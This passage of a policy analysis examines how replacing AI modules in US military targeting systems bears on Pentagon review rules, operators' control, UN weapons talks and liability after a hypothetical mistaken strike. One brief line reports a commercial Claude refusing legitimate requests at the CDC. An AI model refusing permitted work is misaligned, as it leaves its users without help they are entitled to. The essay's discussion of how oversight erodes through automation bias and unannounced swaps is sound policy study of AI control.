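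**The prioritiser.** Forty vehicles scattered across a province are not obviously a specific target group, because the Department of Defense's examples, such as a formation of enemy tanks, are grouped in some way in the real world. But if the screen identifies each vehicle and the officer approves the list, the officer has arguably selected forty individual targets, though whether a single approval gives the officer real control over all forty is a separate question.

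The result changes if the prioritiser can alter the list after approval. Suppose the officer approves "the ten most threatening launchers in this sector during the next hour", and the software fills the list as new tracks arrive. The officer has approved a description, and the software selects the targets that fit it. If the weapons engage those targets without another human decision, the system meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. A programme could avoid this by freezing the list at approval and requiring the officer to approve any addition.

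The pairing module makes the system autonomous if it may send drones against any launcher in a zone without an operator approving each target, because a class of targets is not a specific group. The change needs senior review even if the drones have served for years as semi-autonomous weapons, because the directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. A defensive exemption might apply if the module directed interceptors against missiles approaching a base and an operator could stop the interceptors.

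The new function may also be present but switched off. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review if the military intends to use the autonomous one. If not, the weapon can remain exempt, but a combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region or for a particular mission, must then ensure that nobody modifies it to operate outside the exemption without specific approval. An administrator who turns the function on could therefore create a need for senior approval by changing one setting. The rule is strict, but its effect depends on the administrator recognising that the setting has legal significance.

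Suppose officials approved a loitering munition that hunts radars in a stated area, and the programme later replaces its algorithm with another vendor's. The missions, environment and targets stay the same. The new algorithm finds 95% of radars instead of 90%, but it also mistakes civilian communications masts for radars twice as often. Under a behavioural reading, the doubled error rate is a good reason for a new review, because the officials had to consider risks to things that are not targets. Programme managers could reply that the weapon still hunts the same radars in the same place, and finds more of them. The directive doesn't settle the argument unless the original approval limited such errors.

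### Legal review reaches further

Many states must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, the services and defence agencies must have lawyers review plans to acquire or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

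The legal review requirement covers more swaps than the senior review does. It includes semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive doesn't limit it to substantial modifications. A new classifier in a weapon whose operators select each target would seem to need a legal review, although it needs no senior approval. But the directive doesn't define "modification", so a service could argue that a routine software update is maintenance.

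Lawyers also need different evidence from what engineers usually report. An overall accuracy score can hide new errors in identifying ambulances, which matter more in law than errors about supply lorries because the law of war gives medical vehicles special protection. The integrator therefore has to report which objects the new model misidentifies, how it labels them, and under which conditions, before a legal review can add much.

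### Does command software count as a weapon?

All four results could change if the module runs on a headquarters server, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. It takes that term from the department's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services needed to make them self-sufficient. The pairing module looks like part of the weapon system if a drone can't find or attack anything without it, but the case is weaker if the module only sends suggestions to a crew that could fight without them.

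Deciding whether a swap needs new approval is harder when different services own the parts. Suppose the Army runs the server and the Air Force owns the drones. The Air Force may regard its drones as remotely directed weapons with no autonomy, and the Army may regard its server as an information system. Together, the server and drones may select and engage targets without a human decision, but neither service would necessarily submit the combination for review. The directive requires the services to submit autonomous weapons for approval, but it doesn't specify which service is responsible when the autonomy arises only from connecting their systems.

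CSIS proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal starts with a new definition in regulation, followed by doctrine, tactics, training and closer work with industry. The definition would remove most of the doubt about the pairing module, since software that selected and engaged targets through another service's drones would itself need approval. It would also give reviewers a baseline for later versions of that software. This suits modular systems, because the drones may stay the same for years while the software that directs them changes every few months.

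Clarifying the existing definitions, as Just Security prefers, would let programmes keep the categories they know and spare lawyers from reinterpreting every earlier approval. It might be enough to add one sentence stating that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets. For the pairing module, the two proposals may differ little in practice, because either should lead to a senior review.

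Neither would do much about the new classifier as long as an officer approves each strike. CSIS's broader idea of covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill could include it. But if the Pentagon had 25 command systems that each took 16 new models a year, reviewing every replacement would mean 400 reviews a year, or more than one every working day. The reviewers would be some of the department's busiest officials, and they would soon be signing papers they had not read.

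A lighter check would be more realistic for modules that influence an officer's choice but don't make it. For example, the working group could review a comparison with the approved baseline and send only large changes to the senior officials. The directive would need amending to make that consultation compulsory, and the group would need more staff.

CSIS is not alone in wanting such a check. In September 2026, witnesses told the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final one (Oliverio). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, raised the more basic objection that the 2023 directive revised the original policy without radically changing it and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. Changing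 the definition of a weapon system would not meet that objection, because the Pentagon could still approve the weapons it reviewed.

### Few known reviews

Little public evidence shows how officials interpret these rules. By 2019, seven years after the original directive, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The Pentagon was then starting Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the programme as likely to bring forward decisions on lethal autonomous weapons, but no public list of approvals followed.

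The lack of known reviews has several possible explanations. The exemptions are broad, and developers can keep a weapon semi-autonomous by having an operator select targets, as with Anduril's Altius drones. The Pentagon may also have reviewed weapons in secret. If developers avoid the review by keeping an operator in place, a later module that removes the operator's decision should trigger the weapon's first review by the officials. If secret approvals exist, their scope determines which new algorithms need another review, and outsiders can't check whether programmes have stayed within it.

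Congress should know more than the public does, because the Pentagon must report to it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could show how many weapons went through the review. They would be more useful for judging swaps if they also included the number of modified weapons that programmes decided not to submit for review.

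Programmes may not always apply the rules strictly on their own. In October 2026 GAO reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding concerns AI guidelines in general and doesn't show that any programme evaded a senior review. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles. For a weapon exempt from senior review, the main remaining safeguards are that requirement, testing and legal review.

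### What Congress might change

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how Trump's order to revise the directive made a fairly obscure document central to Washington's argument over AI and the use of force. Some senators wanted limits that the Pentagon could not revise alone. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). That summer, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

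After committee approval, both chambers still have to agree on the final defence bill and the president has to sign it. It is unclear whether these provisions have survived that process. If they became law, the Pentagon could not set them aside as it can its own policies, unless Congress allowed exceptions. A requirement for human authority could rule out some uses of the pairing module, but it would not determine when a new classifier or algorithm needs another review. For that, Congress would have to define a substantial change, or require the Pentagon to define it for each weapon and keep the approved baseline.

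The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will need Congress's attention for a similar reason. According to Vincent, Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of uncrewed weapons, and the target date for it to begin operating, given in an internal memo of November 30, is October 1, 2027. The directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review. Other combatant commands must use weapons within their approvals, but the directive does not require them to submit weapons for review. If the new command starts buying weapons and replacing their software, either the revised directive or the law that creates the command should make it responsible for requesting reviews.

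## Can operators keep control of a system whose parts keep changing?

If an operator selects each target, a new classifier can enter service without senior review, no matter how differently it behaves from the old one. The operator is then the last check on its mistakes. That check works only if the operator knows when to doubt the classifier, which operators learn mostly from experience with a particular model.

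### What control requires

The term "meaningful human control" began in the political debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that people can trace whatever the system does to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system.

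Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require anyone to press a button for each shot, so an automatic gun could meet both of their conditions. A strike might meet neither if an exhausted officer approved it without being able to judge the recommendation.

The conditions are adapted from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. If a surgeon secretly rewired someone's brain, the patient would not have accepted the new mechanism. An officer who has learned how a classifier behaves and agreed to rely on it is in a similar position when it is replaced overnight.

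Tracking depends on how the system behaves, so it can continue after a swap that nobody notices. If the commander wants ambulances spared and the new classifier recognises more of them, tracking has improved, even if the officer never hears of the change. But tracking can also fail without anyone changing an order. The software may store a commander's choice between missed launchers and false alarms only as a threshold of 0.9, and a new model can produce a very different balance at the same threshold. A system can also follow the vendor's reasons instead of the user's, as when the commercial version of Claude refused legitimate requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

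Tracing is more fragile than tracking. When the module changes, the officer at the display loses part of their understanding of the system, whether or not they notice. An engineer at the integrator may understand the new classifier well, so the system could still formally meet the tracing condition. But neither of them knows both how the classifier fails and what is happening on the road tonight. An unannounced upgrade can therefore improve tracking while damaging tracing.

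### When a better model makes a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested how a change in an AI adviser affects the people using it. Workers made decisions about simple objects with the AI's advice. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares, so workers could learn when to ignore it. The researchers then updated the AI. For one group, the update added no new kinds of error. For example, the AI might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors the workers had not met before. The researchers also looked at how workers did without an update.

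The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one made them worse even though the AI had become more accurate. Each time, workers learned the original pattern and their results settled, then the update disrupted those results before they settled again. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learned a pattern more easily if it involved fewer conditions and if the AI always failed when those conditions were met. If a military classifier sometimes failed on muddy lorries seen from the north, its failures would be hard to learn for both reasons.

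In an invented example of how the effect arises, a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles in a shift, 100 at dusk and another 100 in rain. The officer has time to check 100 by hand and gets 95 right. The old classifier gets 60 wrong at dusk, 2 in rain and 8 in other conditions, so the officer has learned to check the dusk vehicles. The new classifier gets 2 wrong at dusk, 40 in rain and 5 in other conditions.

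| | Old classifier, officer checks dusk | New classifier, officer still checks dusk | New classifier, officer checks rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own errors | 70 | 47 | 47 |
| Errors left after the officer's checks | 15 | 50 | 12 |

The new classifier makes a third fewer mistakes, but until the officer changes habits, the team lets through more than three times as many as before. For a while, the officer's checks make the results slightly worse, because the new classifier is better at dusk than the officer.

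Engineers can measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

In the example, compatibility is about 95% overall, but almost all of the missing 5% occurs in rain, when the officer doesn't check. An integrator should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each condition that operators use to decide what to check.

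Developers can also train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

total loss = ordinary error + λ × new error

A "new error" here is one that the updated model makes on a case the old model got right, and a larger λ gives these errors more weight. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that developers could trade some accuracy for compatibility. Martinez, Gal and colleagues improved that trade-off in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) by fitting the penalty to individual users. The improvement averaged around 20% and reached 300% for some users.

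Personal versions would be hard to manage in a command system, since sixty officers could mean sixty classifiers to test. The general penalty is more practical, but a rival vendor needs to know which cases the old model got right. The government could supply a set of labelled cases with the old model's answers, if its contract allows this. It would have to keep these cases separate from the hidden test data, or the new vendor could train on the test data.

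The experiment shows that the effect is real, but not how large it would be in a headquarters. Objects of different colours and shapes are far simpler than radar tracks. The workers could also recover by learning the new pattern, whereas an officer in wartime may never find out that a vehicle dismissed as a lorry was a launcher. No comparable experiment with military crews and successive AI models appears to be public.

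A rough calculation suggests that relearning on the job could be slow. Suppose the officer later learns the truth about 1 in 200 unchecked labels. Of the 40 errors in rain, the officer would discover 0.2 per shift, or one every five shifts. If the officer needs three examples to suspect a pattern, that takes 15 shifts on average, or about three working weeks. A command system that takes sixteen new models a year gets one every 23 days, so the officer would work out one module's weakness at about the time the next module arrived.

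### How the operator's role shrinks

Operators also find it harder to judge a machine when they do less of the work themselves. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, describes how air-defence operators changed from controllers into supervisors as the systems took over more of the detecting, tracking and engaging. Bode and Watts argue that the remaining role is small but extremely demanding. In a crisis, an operator has to judge very quickly whether to trust a system whose workings they may not understand.

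Their argument covers accidents like the Patriot shootdowns. Air defence allows unusually little time for thought, so the argument may overstate the problem for slower kinds of targeting. It still describes how control can shrink without anyone deciding to give it up, because each new feature takes over only a little more of the work. Modular systems make such additions easier. An upgrade that fuses tracks better gives the officer less reason to look at the raw video, and after a year the officer may have lost the skill to read it.

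Lauren Kahn, who warned that Maven's users would go on checking for Claude's mistakes, had already studied automation bias in a 2024 experiment with Michael Horowitz. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from people or from AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' reliance on the advice also depended on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

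The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among trained officers. But it gives commanders a reason to be careful with short briefings, because telling a crew that a new classifier outscored the last one could increase their trust before they learn anything about its faults.

Oliverio reported that critics at the September hearing on Capitol Hill warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. The number of people who checked the targets isn't public, but ten officers sharing them equally would each have had about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough to examine one target carefully, but it leaves little time to compare dozens of past recommendations, which is how someone would discover that a new model keeps making the same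 mistake.

### What could keep operators in control

The most basic protection is to tell operators about every change, including changes to prompts and thresholds. NSPM-11 would prevent companies from materially modifying important AI systems without the government's knowledge, but a notice to a programme office doesn't help the officer on the night shift. That officer needs a sentence such as "This classifier is better than the last one at dusk and worse in rain", based on the integrator's tests. A version number on the display doesn't help much. If there are several changes a month, the integrator should also mark the ones that require operators to work differently, or people will stop reading the notices.

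Operators then need to practice with the module before they use it in operations. Shadow running provides good material for this. In the earlier example, the old and new modules disagreed on 50 tracks per shift, or 350 in a week of daily shifts. Once analysts have established which module was right, officers can work through these cases and see the answers. The period of disruption that Bansal and colleagues observed would then happen in a classroom instead of during an operation.

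The training doesn't have to take much staff time. Two hours for each of 60 officers, sixteen times a year, is 1,920 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The integrator could plant known errors among the exercises and hold back the new module until crews catch at least as many as they did with the old one. That would test the crew and module together, so a high accuracy score for the classifier alone wouldn't be enough to pass.

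Displays should stay stable too, so that a red icon or a confidence of 0.9 means the same after the swap. Otherwise officers have to learn a new screen along with a new module. However, an unchanged screen also encourages officers to trust the new module as they trusted the old one. The integrator could keep the layout and the meaning of the scores constant, and clearly mark the new module's output for its first few weeks.

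No module should be able to change or override the fixed limits that a separate program enforces, such as the area, time and number of strikes. These limits keep the commander's earlier decision in force whichever vendor's model is running. A new prioritiser could change which vehicle comes first on the list, but it couldn't authorise an eleventh strike after the commander had allowed ten. The protection disappears if an administrator can change the limits along with the model, so changing them should require the commander's approval.

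An officer at the display should also be able to immediately stop using a module that seems to be failing and continue by hand or with a simpler tool. Restoring the old module, with its thresholds and prompts, is a bigger decision, which the commander on watch could make with advice from the integrator. People often prefer what they know, so an officer who dislikes the new classifier after one bad night may ask for the old one even if it is worse. The crew also needs to be told about each change, because they can't ask to reverse one they don't know about.

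### Does replaceability itself give people control?

Supporters of modular systems can argue that all this defines control too narrowly. If engineers can't replace a bad classifier, knowing its faults mainly helps an operator predict its next mistake. Replaceable modules let a force remove a component that keeps mislabelling ambulances, which is the most direct way to restore tracking. The faults that Patriot and Gettysburg crews lived with show how dangerous it can be to leave a known problem in place.

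Having competing modules also helps people judge what each one is doing. If two classifiers label the same track differently, the officer has a reason to look more closely. This warning is weaker when both classifiers are built on the same base model, but a buyer with several suppliers can try to avoid that.

A supplier has less power to pressure a military that can replace it. The Pentagon was concerned about such pressure in its dispute with Anthropic. But a vendor's limits can also protect people, and replacing Claude ended one such limit, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon can therefore gain control over its suppliers without giving the officer or the public any more control.

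These arguments are strongest when the old module is bad, changes are infrequent and the people using the system help to choose them. They are much weaker for small, routine upgrades. In the example with dusk and rain, the team eventually makes 12 errors per shift instead of 15, but it makes 50 per shift while the officer is relearning. If relearning takes 15 shifts, the team makes 525 more errors than it would have made with the old module. At three fewer errors per shift, it needs another 175 shifts to offset them, and it would never do so if a new model arrived every 23 days. If training before the swap removes the relearning period, the gain begins on the first shift.

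If the enemy adopts a new camouflage and the old classifier starts missing 200 vehicles a shift, even a crew with no training on the replacement would probably do better with it. A commander therefore needs to know the current module's failure rate and how long the crew will need to adapt before deciding whether to upgrade this month.

### From people who initiate to people who supervise

US targeting doctrine may change the role of operators. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The revision allows for more use of AI in designating targets. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the changes to several years of study and to lessons from past operations.

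Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. According to the same article, the speed of future war and rivals' success with AI may also require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is Russian state media and was summarising a Western report in Chinese, so the exact wording is uncertain.

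If the summary is right, shifting to AI-initiated actions would make swaps riskier. An officer who has to initiate a strike must at least form a reason for it, and may reject a poor recommendation in the process. A supervising officer has to act only when something looks wrong. To notice that, they need to know how the current module usually fails, and after a swap they no longer do.

### The human role in the UN talks

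Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On September 4, 2026, an expert group under the convention agreed on elements for a possible future instrument. The elements describe an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator, resulting in loss of life.

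According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, not on its purpose. The US directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by what people intend it to do. Under the UN description, a chain of modules that could fire without approval might count as autonomous even if an officer currently approves every strike. If the chain can't fire without the officer, neither the description nor any rules on human control based on it would apply.

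Swapping modules makes this description hard to apply. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that a network may use one sensor to find a target now and another an hour later. People may be unable to establish in advance which combination of parts forms the weapon. A new pairing module could therefore turn a collection of existing systems into an autonomous weapon.

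The draft before the final session was fairly specific about human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components, including oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on targets and on the time, place and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the system. Only a human would be able to change the target and mission parameters.

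The last of these would do little to prevent unwanted swaps. An earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows that the drafters were thinking of a system that changes its own mission parameters, for example by learning during an operation. When an administrator installs a new classifier, a human has made the change, and the parameters may look the same as before. The officer who has to rely on the new classifier might have had no part in the change.

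Other parts of that December 2025 draft, which delegates later changed, would help operators more. Under it, states "should" review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would cover many new classifiers. They "should" also provide understandable interfaces, train people in the system's capabilities and limitations, and reduce automation bias.

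One late change affects tracing. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch explained in September that this is difficult to ensure, so the revised text required only that understanding be possible (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Diplomats can realistically agree on that standard, but a test report in an integrator's files might satisfy it even if the officer has never seen the report.

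The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks that operators can't exercise meaningful control without testing and predictability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the draft's requirements for both but wanted tighter limits on targets. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the targets of others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude objects whose status can change, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. The restriction would still apply after a change of vendor, although the new classifier would have to distinguish a tank from a bus.

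Even governments that accepted the September text disagree on how much control it requires. Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a later meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its own forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted humans always to remain in control and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

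The review conference in November did not resolve this. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked one, and that the 128 countries will continue talking until 2028. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes the outcome more favourably. Experts have two years to draw up rules, although governments left open whether these will be legally binding. For modular systems, the experts would need to settle whether replacing a classifier counts as changing a weapon's parameters, and whether the required human approval must come from the commander or can come from anyone with an administrator's password.

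## Who answers for a failure when many vendors built the system?

Suppose an integrator installs a rival vendor's classifier in a five-module command system. A week later, in heavy rain, the new classifier labels a bus "launcher" with 0.93 confidence. The system shows officers only tracks that score above 0.9, and the old classifier would have scored the bus at 0.71. The prioritiser ranks the bus second, the pairing module offers a loitering munition, and an officer approves the strike after 50 seconds. The munition kills 14 civilians. Directive 3000.09 calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

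An inquiry then finds that the vendor had trained the classifier on very few images of buses in rain, and had disclosed this on page 140 of a technical document. The integrator had found the weakness in testing and recommended raising the threshold to 0.97, but nobody had done so. The commander had accepted the swap based on a one-page summary, which correctly described the new classifier as more accurate overall. Nobody had told the officer about the problem with rain. Any of them might have prevented the strike, so each can point to someone else who might have done so.

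### The officer, the commander and the approving officials

The officer is unlikely to be criminally liable. War crimes generally require intent, although some courts have also convicted people who recklessly accepted the risk to civilians. The officer believed the target was a missile launcher, and under the law of war, such decisions are judged on the information reasonably available at the time. Military law can punish negligence as dereliction of duty, but a prosecutor would have to show that a careful officer with a minute to decide would have rejected a score of 0.93. An officer who had learned over a year that such scores were usually right would have a good defense.

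The commander might seem easier to prosecute, because the doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Its main requirements are that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Treaties word the knowledge requirement differently. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. Under the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of weapons, the commander must at least have had information that should have made them aware of the crimes. The United States has joined neither treaty but recognises the doctrine.

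In the bus case, the doctrine fails earlier because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The officer made an honest mistake, and a classifier can't commit a crime. If the commander had known that the classifier mistook buses for launchers and used it in the rain anyway, a prosecutor could consider the commander's own recklessness instead.

Swaps make a commander's knowledge harder to prove in either case. A year of complaints about the old classifier doesn't warn a commander about the new one's faults, so each replacement partly resets what the commander has reason to know. The integrator's report could count as a warning if it reached the commander, but here only the summary did. But a commander who hears about the strike on the first bus and leaves the same classifier and threshold in place can no longer claim ignorance.

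Military accountability goes further than criminal law. A superior can reprimand or remove the commander for poor supervision without proving a crime.

No senior Pentagon official approved this swap, because an officer selected each target, which exempted the weapon from senior review. A programme manager approved it and can answer for accepting an incomplete summary. If the three senior officials had approved the system, they would answer mainly to the president and Congress. A court would probably find their decision too far removed from the strike to support a criminal charge, unless they had known of the fault.

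### What the state owes

International law treats the acts of a country's armed forces as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A country whose citizens died on the bus therefore doesn't have to work out which module failed, and the attacking state can't avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor.

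The injured country still has to show that the attack broke an international obligation, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks one. Its best argument may be that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. The test report would be important evidence, because changing the threshold was plainly feasible. If an ally had supplied the radar or the fusion module, two states might share responsibility.

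Even a strong claim may never reach a judgment, because international courts need the states' consent to hear a case. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability.

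Under state responsibility, families can be compensated even if no culprit is identified. But it doesn't require anyone to find out why the classifier failed, so a government could pay the families and keep using the same threshold.

### When can victims sue a company?

Suing the US government is difficult because federal law preserves its immunity for combat activities in wartime. The companies have a separate protection, which the Supreme Court established in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash at sea but drowned because he could not escape the helicopter. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, should not have designed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

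By five votes to four, the court held that a company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a supplier would have a reason to hide risks, because it might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no penalty for staying silent.

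Two examples in the opinion suggest how the defence might apply to AI modules. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. If the government orders standard helicopters by model number, it hasn't shown any particular interest in which way their hatches open.

An open interface is much like a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its design. It requires the classifier to send a track number, a label and a score, but doesn't specify how to distinguish a bus from a launcher. A vendor that sold a standard commercial model on those terms would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if officials had approved a limit on false alarms in rain and the classifier had met it. The contracts that make modules easier to test could therefore also protect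 their vendors in court. That seems fair if officials understood the error rate they were accepting. But Justice Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an officer who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it.

The duty to warn also works poorly for learned models. It covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a vendor that never tests its classifier in rain has no rain failures to disclose. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stricter rule partly because it would have discouraged contractors from helping with the design. In the bus case, the vendor disclosed that its training data was limited, but a court would have to decide whether a sentence on page 140 was a sufficient warning.

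The U.S. Supreme Court limited contractors' protection further in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A suicide bomber who worked for a Fluor subcontractor had injured a soldier at a US base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Six justices allowed the soldier's claim to go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. They read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the claimant challenges. A classifier vendor that ignored a contractual duty to train on images taken in rain couldn't escape a claim just because the strike happened in a war.

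The closest precedent, however, favours the companies. Families of people on Flight 655 also sued the makers of Aegis, and in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force. Under *Hencely*, federal law overrides state law only where the challenged conduct can fairly count as the military's own. Although the military decided to strike the bus, the vendor chose the training images, so families might have a better chance today if they based their claim on the training. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim involving an AI targeting module.

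Another recent ruling may help the families get internal documents as evidence. Manfredi's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously decided that contractors cannot appeal at once when a trial judge rejects the defence that they followed government directions, so the case continues. The three dissenters in *Hencely* worried about how such lawsuits would affect sensitive combat information and the government's ability to wage war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could bar such suits, as it did for atomic weapons testing, or clarify contractors' liability.

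### When no company is the integrator

Sikorsky built Boyle's helicopter, so his father knew whom to sue. Suppose instead that the government writes the interfaces, buys the modules and joins them itself. The vendors can show that the classifier's messages had the right format and that the prioritiser ranked the tracks as promised. The government chose to leave the threshold at 0.9, but it is immune, so the families could prove that the whole system was badly designed and still have nobody to sue.

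A company acting as the integrator is a more promising defendant, at least if its contract made it responsible for adjusting the threshold. It would reply that it recommended 0.97 and the programme office didn't act. The outcome could depend on who had the authority to change the threshold.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders, divides this authority among several bodies. By August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers (applications, data, infrastructure and data transport), each under its own Army programme manager.

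In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer. Lockheed Martin remained the lead for the 25th Infantry Division, where it will tailor applications and help install Anduril's layer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. Nine companies won $93.6 million in contracts to build applications that same month, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

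If the bus strike happened on such a platform, the classifier might be one company's application, its scores would pass through Anduril's data layer, and Lockheed might have adapted the display. At least two programme managers would also be involved. GAO found advantages in this flexibility because the Army can revisit its choices and add technology as it improves. But the Army bought the two software prototypes through agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, so it can't rely on its standard clauses and has to negotiate who answers for the combination. Every deployed configuration should have one named integrator with the power to refuse a swap.

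### Many hands and one chain of command

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the bus case, the thin training data, the unchanged threshold, the incomplete summary and the quick approval all contributed to the strike in this way. The strike might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, but none was enough to cause it alone.

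The official American answer is that the chain of command is always accountable. In NSPM-11, the White House bases public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". A good argument for this is that commanders who must answer for every strike, and cannot share the blame with engineers and vendors, have more reason to question a new module and demand better tests.

That motive can help only if the commander receives the full test report and can reject the module. A commander who gets a one-page summary of software that others chose must answer for it but has little power to change it. Commanders' responsibility would better match their power if they could keep the old version until someone had shown them the new one's faults.

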